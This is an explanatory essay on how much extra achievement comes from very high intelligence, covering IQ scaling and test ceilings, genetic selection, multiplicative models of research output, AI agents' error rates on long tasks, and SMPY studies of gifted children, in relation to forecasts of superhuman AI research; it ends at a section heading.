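# Returns to very high intelligence, recent human evolution, and the distance to superhuman research ability

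## What is being asked, and how is high ability measured?

"Returns to ability" means how much more a person achieves for a given increase in measured ability. These returns are hardest to estimate at the top of the human range. A few scientists seem to have achieved far more than colleagues who were themselves extremely able, and the mathematician John von Neumann is the usual example. A small advantage in ability may have produced a large difference in results, the advantage may have been larger than it looks, or luck and opportunity may explain much of the difference.

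The answer matters to people who forecast AI, because they have to guess what happens after AI systems match human researchers. If small leads in ability produce large leads in research, a modest further improvement could produce systems that far outperform the best scientists. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. That argument requires only that AI can replace human researchers, so steep returns above the human level would add to that progress. The economics newsletter Noahpinion reports a conjecture by François Chollet, who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, that intelligence has diminishing returns. It also reports a rival explanation for AI's slow economic impact, that governance and other frictions hold the technology back. Either would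 produce the same economic figures, so we can't use those figures to tell which explanation is right.

The reasoning that leads from human genius to AI forecasts has three steps:

1. Small differences in ability near the top of the human range produce large differences in achievement. This fails if luck, opportunity or choice of field accounts for most of the gap.
2. Natural selection shifted human cognition within the last few thousand years, using variants that people already carried, so a large gain in ability needs no new design. This fails if the variants that spread did so because of some other trait.
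3. AI systems will therefore need little further improvement to go from matching human researchers to clearly surpassing them. This fails if a step up in building AI doesn't correspond to a step up among people.

If one step is wrong, the evidence for the others is unaffected. The forecast in the third step could come true even if the first two are false, since AI systems might surpass people through speed or numbers. Dwarkesh Patel made part of the connection between the steps in a 2026 interview with the Harvard geneticist David Reich, *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* (Dwarkesh Podcast). He asked whether intelligence could rise well above human levels, given that human evolution also selected for many other traits, while AI developers train almost entirely for intelligence.

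### General ability and the IQ scale

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, arithmetic or pattern puzzles, tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations g. Lubinski (2004) describes general intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. The correlations alone don't show that g is a single thing in the brain.

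An IQ score is a practical stand-in for g. The test maker gives the test to a large sample, ranks the raw scores within each age group, and assigns each rank the number it would have on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15\,\Phi^{-1}(r)$$

Here $r$ is the share of the age group that scores lower, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of SDs. A child who outscores 97.7% of her age group gets 130, whether she solved one more puzzle than the next child down or ten more. The scale therefore measures how rare a score is. On the normal curve, about 1 person in 44 reaches 130, 1 in 740 reaches 145, 1 in 32,000 reaches 160 and 1 in 3.5 million reaches 175. The test maker imposes this curve, so its shape is not evidence of how problem-solving power is spread among people.

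Equal steps in points therefore need not be equal steps in ability. Jacob and Rothstein (2016) make this criticism of test scores in general in *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems*. Researchers routinely treat a rise from 400 to 450 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as the same improvement as a rise from 700 to 750, an assumption Jacob and Rothstein call entirely unwarranted. In their example, a child taking a three-item test earns one point for reciting the alphabet, one for recognising letters and one for reading fluently. The last point plausibly represents far more learning than the second. The choice of test and scale can also change findings. Jacob and Rothstein cite work by Bond and Lang in which the change in a score gap between two groups of American pupils, from kindergarten to third grade, ranged from zero to 0.6 SD depending on the test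 and the rescaling.

This makes it hard to say that returns rise with IQ. Suppose some kind of output doubles with every 15 points, so that it curves upward when plotted against IQ. If the scale is relabelled so that each person's score is $2^{\text{IQ}/15}$, everyone keeps the same rank, but the curve becomes a straight line. The claim has meaning only when someone names an outcome with its own units, such as patents or dollars, and compares people at known levels of rarity. For example, the number of times more patents people produce at the 1-in-10,000 level than at the 1-in-100 level does not depend on how the scale is labelled.

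Some economists build the scale from an outcome, for example by replacing each test score with the average years of schooling that pupils with that score eventually complete. Jacob and Rothstein think the steps on such a scale are plausibly equal, but they warn that a scale built from schooling may not agree with one built from earnings. A scale built from an outcome also makes returns in that outcome constant by construction, so researchers cannot use it to test whether those returns rise at higher scores.

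### Where the tests run out

Ranking people at the top of the ability range is hard because there are so few of them. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to extend the fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children upward for highly gifted children. The test's norm sample had 2,200 children, and only 16 of them scored 150 or more on at least one of its more than a dozen composites. Under a normal distribution, about one child in a sample of that size would score 150 or more on any given composite, and most likely none would reach 160. The extended scale still runs to 210, a score expected in about one person in nine trillion.

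The tests also have too few hard questions. On the extended norms, a child aged eleven years and four months gets a subtest score of 24 for solving 31 of the matrix puzzles (abstract patterns with a missing piece) and 27 for solving all 32. Those three points are one SD on a subtest, equivalent to 15 points on the IQ scale, so a single lapse of attention can lower the subtest score by a full SD.

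Raiford and colleagues tried the new norms on 108 highly gifted children. About 43% got a higher full-scale IQ than under the old norms, and the highest score rose from 156 to 162. The new norms therefore separate some children whose scores the old ceiling had compressed, though a wider spread of scores doesn't establish that the extra points predict anything later in life. The children's profiles were also uneven, with an average of 141 on verbal comprehension and 113 on processing speed. Some of that unevenness is expected when children are selected for high scores, but it still means a single number describes them poorly. An older remedy for a low ceiling is to give gifted children a test made for an older age group. Warne (2012), in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, lists a higher ceiling and better reliability among the usual reasons for doing this.

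Random error is a further problem because very high scores tend to include some lucky ones. On a test with a reliability of 0.9, 90% of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between people. The best estimate of the true score of someone who scores 160 is then 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 154. Random error also usually flattens the measured relation between scores and achievement. *The use of cognitive ability measures as explanatory variables in regression analysis* (Junker, Schofield and Taylor, 2012) examines what goes wrong when researchers treat a test score as ability itself, which nobody observes directly.

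More than about 3 to 4 SD above the mean, an IQ score from an ordinary test is mostly extrapolation. If a study finds no extra achievement among higher scorers in that range, the reason might only be that the test doesn't measure differences in ability at that level.

### Genes, scores and selection

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait, within a given population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. It is a ratio, so it can change without any change in the genes. If every child received identical schooling, one environmental source of differences in test scores would disappear and heritability would tend to rise. A heritability estimate within one population gives no information about why two populations differ.

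To find the variants involved, geneticists run a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests millions of genetic variants one by one for correlation with a trait across many people. They can add up a person's variants, each weighted by its association, to get a polygenic score. These scores predict IQ weakly. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, a newsletter's attack on commercial IQ prediction, collects the published figures. A score trained on a short IQ test explained 2.9% of the variance in people outside the training sample. A score trained on years of education in about 3 million people explained roughly 6%, equivalent to 3.7 IQ points. By comparison, one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by about 8 points on average. The first figure is probably a little low, because a short, noisy test makes any predictor look worse. Still, even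 a perfect score built from the variants that a GWAS captures would explain only an estimated 19% or so of the variance.

Much of the correlation isn't causal either. A variant can show up in a GWAS because it affected a person's parents, or because it is near the causal variant. Researchers can use family data to isolate the effects that variants have on the people who carry them. For IQ, The Infinitesimal reports that these effects explain 14% of the variance, compared with 24% for all GWAS variants in the same study.

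Directional selection pushes a variant or a trait steadily one way. The selection coefficient, $s$, gives its strength as the proportional reproductive advantage per generation that a variant confers. Suppose that a variant has a frequency of 10% and an advantage of 1%. In each generation the ratio of gene copies with the variant to copies without it grows by 1%:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t$$

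The ratio starts at 1 to 9, or 0.11. After 100 generations (2,500 to 3,000 years), it has grown 2.7-fold to 0.30, and the frequency is 23%. The frequency would reach 50% after about another 120 generations.

Frequencies also change by chance, which is called drift. Over the same 100 generations, drift would typically move this variant by about 2 percentage points in a breeding population of 10,000 and by about 7 in a population of 1,000. A 1% advantage usually changes the frequency by more than drift does. Reich likewise says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that selection of this strength works well even in a population of 1,000.

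Migration can mimic selection much more closely. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 10% in a population and 40% among newcomers, who contribute 40% of the next population's ancestry. Its frequency rises to 22% in a few generations, although it helped nobody to have more children. Reich describes something like this in Europe about 4,500 years ago, when herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas contributed 40–80% of the ancestry and almost every variant changed sharply in frequency. Such differences in gene frequency between groups with different ancestry are called population structure, and they can also mislead a GWAS. If one group gets more schooling for purely social reasons, every variant that is more common in that group will appear to promote schooling.

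Many variants with tiny effects influence cognitive traits. If 1,000 independent variants have equal effects and each has a frequency of 50%, a shift of only 1.1 percentage points at each, in the direction that raises the polygenic score, raises the average score by one SD. Nobody could detect the change at any single variant, because drift in the population of 10,000 would typically move each by 3.5 points over 100 generations. But drift moves variants in random directions and mostly cancels in the total, shifting the average by about a tenth of an SD. Adding up many variants can therefore reveal selection that no single variant would. Small errors in the weights can also add up and look like selection if they correlate with ancestry. This is a persistent concern for studies that look for selection on cognition in ancient DNA, including the 2026 study that Reich was discussing.

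### Three meanings of "high returns"

The claim that returns to ability are high can mean three things. The first is only that output rises with ability, even if the gains shrink toward zero. The second, which is stronger, is that each further step in ability adds more than the one before. The third is that ability has a threshold above which something new appears, such as the capacity to solve a kind of problem that people below it never solve however long they try. The first step of the argument about AI needs the second or third claim, so evidence that abler people do better on average isn't enough to support it.

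In the LessWrong thread *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, one participant remarks that all of these patterns occur within the human range, depending on the task. Another offers a simple model in which the chance of success at a task follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as intelligence increases. For example, if each step in ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, the chance of success at the bottom of the curve goes from 2% to 5% to 12%, more than doubling each time. Around the middle it rises by 23 points a step, from 27% to 50% to 73%, and near the top it rises only from 88% to 95% to 98%. The same gain in ability can therefore bring accelerating, steady or diminishing returns, depending on how hard the task is, and a steep enough curve is in practice a threshold.

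If the model is roughly right, the measured returns to high ability depend heavily on which tasks are counted. Almost nobody solves open research problems, which would put most researchers near the bottom of the curve, where returns accelerate. School examinations put able people near the top. A study of grades and a study of major discoveries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same people and both be correct.

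Threshold claims often concern species rather than individuals. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language among eight major transitions in the history of life, alongside sexual reproduction and multicellularity. On that view, human intelligence lies past a tipping point rather than on a continuous spectrum. Even if that is correct, it doesn't favour either side of the AI argument. One side can hold that the important threshold has already been passed and that more ability brings only more of the same, while the other can expect a further threshold above the human range. The comparison between humans and other animals also gives no reason to expect a threshold between a very good mathematician and von Neumann.

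## How could small advantages in ability compound?

Some proposed mechanisms would make output grow exponentially with ability, so each equal gain in ability would add more output than the last. Others multiply everyone's advantage by the same factor, which widens the gaps between people but leaves returns no steeper at the top of the range than in the middle.

### Multiplying skills

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who later promoted eugenics, proposed a mechanism of the exponential kind. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in simpler acts, such as running a mile. The publication rates followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, so most researchers publish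 little and a few publish an enormous amount.

Shockley's explanation was that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. The ecologist Brian McGill lists all eight in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If $p_i$ is a person's chance of clearing hurdle $i$, then

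$$\text{publication rate} \propto p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_8$$

Someone who is 50% more likely than the average researcher to clear each of eight hurdles publishes $1.5^8 = 25.6$ times as much. This is possible only if the average researcher's chance of clearing each hurdle is two-thirds or less, since no chance can exceed 1.

The formula leads to a log-normal distribution because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve. For example, suppose the eight factors are independent and the natural logarithm of each has an SD of 0.35. About 1 person in 1,900 then produces at least 26 times as much as the median researcher. Only about 1 in 19 million is at least 50% above the median on all eight factors, so nearly all of the people who produce this much fall below that level on at least one factor and make up for it on others.

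The more of these factors intelligence improves, the more steeply output rises with it. If one SD of general ability raised all eight by 10%, output would roughly double with each SD, and someone three SDs above average would produce about ten times as much as the average person. If it raised only one factor, the same person would produce only about a third more than average. McGill points out that the last two hurdles involve coping with rejection, which probably depends more on temperament than on intelligence. *Giftedness and genius: crucial differences* likewise treats exceptional achievement as the product of several normally distributed traits. On that view, very high intelligence doesn't make up for a lack of the other traits.

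The physicist Clarence Zener (1968) found that three factors were enough to fit all of Shockley's publication examples, so Shockley's data don't establish that there are eight. With three factors, a person needs to be nearly three times as good at each to produce 26 times as much, which is no longer a small advantage. Zener (1970) also gave every factor an upper limit and reported that the publication rates of 1,539 American clinical chemists fit this version but not a log-normal distribution. If each factor has a limit, so does their product, and a log-normal curve overstates how much the best researchers can outproduce others.

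Highly unequal output is only weak evidence that skills multiply. Other processes also produce a few very high values. Several readers who commented on McGill's article suggested the Matthew effect, in which early success brings money, collaborators and attention, which bring more success. This could produce large differences between people who began with equal ability. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) also warns that a log-normal distribution is hard to tell from a power law, in which extreme values are even more common. *Leaky Pipelines*, a collection of examples of multiplied factors, notes that some reported power laws fit a log-normal better.

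This multiplicative effect weakens when people can share the work. A researcher who writes very badly will publish almost nothing alone, because one factor near zero makes the whole product small. With a co-author who writes well, the weakness hardly matters. Being good at everything is therefore worth less when a team can combine the skills of several people.

Advantages in skill can also multiply through planning. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, describes a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long over each one. The project then takes four times as long, and large projects have many more layers of planning where this can happen. The essay also retells a story in which von Neumann is asked how far a fly travels as it shuttles at 15 miles per hour between two cyclists, who start 20 miles apart and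 ride toward each other at 10 miles per hour. The quick solution is that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann supposedly gave the answer at once and explained that he had summed the infinite series of ever-shorter trips. If the story is true, he calculated so fast that the longer method took him no noticeable extra time.

### Long chains of steps

Multiplication also works within a single task. If a worker gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the longest task the worker can complete at that rate:

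$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% reliability per step, half of all 69-step tasks succeed. Raising reliability to 99.5% halves the error rate, which doubles the task length at which half succeed, to 138 steps. The same half-point gain matters very little at lower reliability, since going from 80% to 80.5% lengthens the task from 3.1 steps to 3.2.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can hide progress in AI. As accuracy on single steps approaches 100%, each improvement looks smaller, but the length of task that a system can complete may still be doubling. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption.

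In one experiment, researchers gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. Each turn, a model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% to produce that result, so the models must have become less reliable as they went on.

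To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models handled long, error-free records almost perfectly, but errors still made them less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not become less accurate when the record contained errors.

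Another test measured how many steps of addition models could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If error rates were constant, the two models would have per-step accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948%, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would correspond to a fivefold difference in the length of task they can complete. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such an artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

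Correcting mistakes lets a worker complete much longer tasks. A worker who makes an error in 1% of steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, has an effective error rate of 0.1%. The task length at which the worker succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693. In ordinary research, where people can usually check and redo their work, an advantage in noticing mistakes may matter more than an advantage in avoiding them.

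### Do AI systems fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied the idea of a constant error rate to more realistic tasks. He used tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, where length means the time a human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each AI agent has a fixed chance of failing per minute of human time. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

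$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

where $T$ is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% success rate at 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which is within the margin of error.

The formula fitted people less well. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data combined people of different abilities, and averaging over them would produce the same pattern.

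Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the risk of failure change during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the overall length of task that an agent can manage. The risk is constant if $k$ is 1, as in Ord's formula, and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems and about 0.37 for people. Because the estimate was below 1 for every system, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

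The choice of formula is far from settled, though. Hamilton found that METR's S-shaped curve fitted better for seven language models and his formula fitted better for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same around a 50% success rate but diverge at very high and very low rates. Ord notes that at a 99% success rate, one formula gives a task length a twentieth of the other's. The data are therefore little help in estimating how long a task AI systems can do with near-perfect reliability.

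Agents may fail at long tasks because those tasks are harder, even if errors don't accumulate over a chain of steps. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's duration as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of length $h$ has a success rate of $h/(h+t)$ on tasks of length $t$. On tasks ten times as long as $h$, it succeeds 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% under Ord's original formula. Hilton says this model explains the data about as well as a constant failure rate does.

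*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) raises a more basic problem with Hamilton's result. If some tasks are easier than others, the risk of failure per step can fall in the combined data even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks have a 5% risk per step and the other half 0.5%. The average success rate is then 77% at 10 steps and 31% at 100. A single constant risk that gave 77% at 10 steps would give only 8% at 100. The combined data therefore make agents look more reliable as they go on, even though their risk within each task stays the same.

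Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two attempts at the same task will usually both succeed or both fail. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task for any AI system. For five leading systems in the earlier release, the results suggested that the risk rises. In the later release, that finding disappeared for all ten leading systems when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same among short and long tasks, and the data are not enough to confirm this.

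How much longer a task a system can complete when it becomes more reliable depends on whether the risk of failure rises or falls during the task. Under Hamilton's formula, halving the risk at every point multiplies the achievable length by $2^{1/k}$. That is a factor of 2 if the risk is constant ($k = 1$), 3.2 if it falls with $k = 0.6$, and 1.4 if it rises with $k = 2$. Researchers haven't determined $k$ precisely, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

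### Knowledge, surroundings and skills that reinforce each other

An advantage can also grow over time. The mathematician Richard Hamming, in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, compared knowledge to compound interest. He claimed that if one of two equally able people works 10% more, that person will produce more than twice as much. The simplest version of this idea makes the speed of learning proportional both to work, $w$, and to what a person already knows, $K$:

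$$\frac{dK}{dt} = r\,w\,K, \qquad K(t) = K_0\,e^{rwt}$$

In this formula, learning 10% faster has the same effect as working 10% more. But a 10% advantage doubles someone's knowledge relative to a colleague's only after the colleague's own knowledge has doubled ten times, a thousandfold increase. Over a 40-year career, that means doubling every four years, which is plausible for a student's first years in a field but hard to believe for a whole working life.

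The result also depends on learning speed rising in proportion to knowledge. If it rises only with the square root of knowledge, a 10% advantage eventually produces a lead that levels off at 21%. Knowledge that goes out of date reduces the advantage further.

Surroundings may also amplify ability. In *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, William Dickens and James Flynn (2001) tried to explain how average IQ scores could have risen by many points within a few decades, much too fast for genetic change, when twin studies attributed most of the differences between adults to genes. They illustrated their answer with basketball. A child who is slightly better than her friends enjoys the game more, plays more often, joins a team and gets coaching, and so becomes much better.

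In a simplified version of their model, ability $A$ is the sum of an initial advantage $G$ and the effect of surroundings $E$, and surroundings improve with ability:

$$A = G + bE, \qquad E = cA, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{G}{1-bc}$$

If $bc$ is 0.5, the final advantage is twice the initial one, and if $bc$ is 0.8, it is five times as large. Identical twins who grow up apart begin with similar advantages and so tend to find similar surroundings. A twin study's estimate of genetic effects then also includes the effects of those surroundings.

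This amplification fails where surroundings don't respond to ability, for instance in a school that teaches every child the same material at the same pace. It also applies the same factor to everyone, so returns rise at the top only if the most able get disproportionately better opportunities. Adult IQ scores already include any amplification that happened in childhood, so treating it as a return to IQ would count it twice.

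Mental skills could reinforce each other in a similar way. A larger vocabulary helps a child to follow an arithmetic lesson, for example, and a better memory helps with both. Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, described this process, which they called mutualism, with equations from ecology for species that help each other grow. In their model each skill eventually settles at

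$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the level that skill $i$ would reach alone and $M_{ij}$ is how much skill $j$ helps it. Take ten skills, each of which adds 5% of its own level to every other. Raising one $K_i$ by 10 points then raises that skill by 10.4 points and each of the other nine by about 0.9, for a total of 18.

Mutualism could also explain g. Even if the ten values of $K_i$ were unrelated, people who are good at one skill would tend to be good at others, and a common factor would appear in their test scores without any single ability causing it. If skills compete for practice time instead, some of the $M_{ij}$ are negative and progress in one skill holds back another. Like the effect of surroundings, mutualism can explain how large differences in ability arise. It doesn't explain how much a person achieves with a given level of ability, because doubling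 every $K_i$ only doubles every skill.

### When rewards diverge and output doesn't

The economist Sherwin Rosen, in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), explained how small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in income. Suppose that a million people each want one recording of a piano concerto, all recordings cost the same, and everyone agrees that one pianist is 1% better than her rival. A performer's income is

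$$\text{income} = \text{profit per copy} \times \text{number of buyers}$$

A slightly better pianist may sell a million copies of a recording while a rival sells none, even though listeners would have lost only 1% in quality without that recording. Rosen's mechanism requires a technology that lets one person serve a huge market at little extra cost, and customers who don't regard a slightly worse performance as a good substitute. It doesn't work for surgeons, who can operate on only so many patients, or in markets where tastes differ widely.

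Science has a similar reward system, because the first person to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. A mathematician who proves a theorem a week before a rival may become famous for it, even though the field would have had a proof a week later without her. Fame, prizes and income can therefore make differences in output look much larger than they are.

Differences in pay can also understate differences in productivity. McGill reports that in Shockley's laboratories the best researchers earned perhaps 50–100% more than average but produced at least ten times as much. Shockley concluded that employers would get far more research for their money by hiring the most productive people, even at much higher salaries.

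### Why returns might flatten

Many tasks have a ceiling on performance. Nobody can do better than the correct answer to a sum, and a crane operator can't work faster than the crane. Second Thoughts notes that chess programs, which reliably beat the best human players, mostly choose openings that people had used for decades, so in this part of the game, at least, humans had already found most of the good moves.

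Slow stages also limit how much a faster thinker can achieve. If a share $f$ of a project consists of thinking and someone does that part $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

When thinking takes half of a project's time and experiments take the rest, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would only double its speed. In Shockley's formula, a 50% improvement in any factor raises output by 50%, whereas here further improvements add less and less unless they shorten the slowest stage.

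Second Thoughts applies this argument to AI research, where training a leading model takes a lot of time and hardware. A million copies of an AI system as gifted as Einstein would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. These constraints would matter less if more capable researchers learn more from each experiment and so need fewer. Second Thoughts therefore leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The lower figure would follow if progress came from a long series of small results, and the higher one if people were routinely missing breakthroughs that the existing data could support.

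More attempts can sometimes replace more ability. If one researcher has a 5% chance of solving a problem and others have 1% each, five of the others have a combined chance of 4.9%. The more able researcher is then worth about five of the others. This holds only if the attempts are independent and people can recognise a correct solution. Extra attempts don't help with a problem that the others could never solve.

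The general argument for logarithmic returns comes from the size of the space that a problem-solver has to search. If there are $b$ options at each step, looking $d$ steps ahead means examining $b^d$ sequences. Someone who can examine $C$ sequences can therefore look ahead

$$d = \frac{\ln C}{\ln b}$$

steps. With ten options at each step, a million sequences cover six steps, and every further step costs ten times as much effort. Foresight then rises only with the logarithm of the resources spent on it.

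This claim is about returns to resources, and it is compatible with accelerating returns to ability. Suppose that each extra step of foresight requires ten times as much computation and doubles the value of the resulting plan. Value then grows exponentially with foresight, but much more slowly than computation.

The argument also assumes that the searcher examines every option. An experienced chess player ignores most legal moves, and good researchers dismiss most possible experiments without trying them. If better judgement cuts the options worth considering from ten to five at each step, someone who can search a million sequences can look 8.6 steps ahead instead of six. Without that judgement, reaching the same depth would take about 380 times as much searching.

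## Does achievement keep rising at the top of the ability range?

Many people believe that extra ability stops mattering above a certain level, often put at an IQ of around 120. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis. If it is true, the first step of the argument from genius to AI fails, but refuting it would not show that returns accelerate, because they could be constant.

### Children in the top 1%

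The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it has followed more than 5,000 gifted Americans. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how children of about 12 or 13 who scored in the top 3% on a school test took the SAT four or five years early. Few had formally studied algebra, so the maths questions tested their reasoning more than their schooling.

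The first three groups, or cohorts, had scores that about 1 in 100, 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000 children of their age reach. For the men in each cohort, the results by age 33 were:

| Cohort | Rarity of qualifying score | Average SAT maths score by age 13 | Any doctorate | Doctorate in maths, computing, engineering or physical science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 537 | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 567 | 31.1% | 13.1% |
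| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 729 | 50.0% | 28.0% |

Only 24 women in the third cohort had a maths score high enough for this comparison, too few for a stable percentage.

The share of men with a doctorate kept rising, which is evidence against a threshold in this range, but it didn't rise faster at higher scores. It rose by about 1.6 percentage points per ten SAT points from the first cohort to the second, and by about 1.2 from the second to the third. The share with a doctorate in maths or a related field more than doubled over the first 30 SAT points, then doubled again over the next 162. These slopes are rough, because SAT points aren't equal steps in ability. The cohorts also came from different parts of the country and took the test up to a decade apart.

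Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) dealt with the differences between cohorts by comparing the top and bottom quarters of maths scores within each of the first two cohorts (1,243 boys and 732 girls in total). The top quarter averaged 620 and the bottom quarter 455. More than twenty years later, the top quarter was ahead in doctorates, income, patents and tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities. This is good evidence that returns continue within the top 1%. It can't show that they accelerate, because two groups give only two points, which fit a straight line as well as a curve.

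*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports outcomes after about three decades for two groups at the 1-in-10,000 level: 320 SMPY participants and 259 people from a similar talent search at Duke University. In the SMPY group, 44% had a doctorate, 15% had a patent and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. The Duke figures were 37%, 9% and 4.3%. Both groups were far more likely to hold a patent than American adults in general, about 1% of whom have one.

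The 1-in-10,000 groups were less far ahead of other gifted people. After four decades, 4.1% of the first two SMPY cohorts had tenure at a major research university (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*). The 1-in-10,000 groups had scores up to a hundred times as rare, but their tenure rates ranged from roughly the same to twice as high. But they had about ten fewer years to get tenure, and tenure is a poor measure of success for people who went into business or medicine.

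Something besides the score clearly affects achievement too. The Duke and SMPY groups met the same cut-off, and the Duke group had fewer doctorates and patents, but 39% of its members had published a peer-reviewed article, compared with 24% in SMPY. Opportunity may also explain part of the high scorers' advantage, because SMPY gave its participants educational help as well as studying them. The highest scorers may have received more advanced teaching or better university places as a result.

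In their 2006 review, Lubinski and Benbow argue against a threshold by noting that the top 1% covers more than a third of the ability range, with IQs from about 137 to over 200. That fraction depends on the scale, because IQs that high are mostly extrapolated.

### How selection hides the effect of ability

Studies of gifted people can also make ability look less important than it is. The first reason is range restriction. If everyone in a sample has similar ability, other causes of success account for most of the differences between them, and the correlation between ability and success shrinks. For a correlation $r$ in the whole population, the correlation in the sample is

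$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the SD of ability in the sample divided by the SD in the population. This assumes that the relation is a straight line and that other causes vary equally at every level of ability. Within the top 1% of a normal distribution, $u$ is about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.5 in the population becomes 0.18. The gain in achievement per SD of ability is the same in both cases. Anyone who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that ability had stopped mattering much.

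Selection on success distorts the results more. Suppose ability and drive are unrelated, both follow a bell curve, and research output is the sum of the two, each measured in SDs above average. A graduate school admits only applicants whose sum is at least 3. Applicants with an ability of 1 need a drive of at least 2, and those admitted have an average drive of 2.4. Applicants with an ability of 3 need only average drive, and those admitted have an average drive of 0.8. The expected output of the two admitted groups is therefore 3.4 and 3.8. Two extra SDs of ability appear to add only 0.4 to output, although they would add 2 among people with equal drive.

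In 2005, 79 academics signed a letter to *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers. Lubinski and Benbow think SMPY refutes this. The study avoids both problems fairly well because it selected people by test score before they had careers, included a wide range of scores within the top 1%, and followed them for decades, which allowed time for rare achievements.

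In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) grouped 1,586 SMPY participants by highest degree. Among people with the same kind of degree, those with higher early maths scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Ability therefore does more than help people get a doctorate. The graduate-school example suggests that this comparison understates the effect of ability, because low scorers who complete a doctorate probably have other strengths. The result is further evidence that returns to ability continue, but it doesn't show whether they accelerate.

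### Looking for a threshold in the whole population

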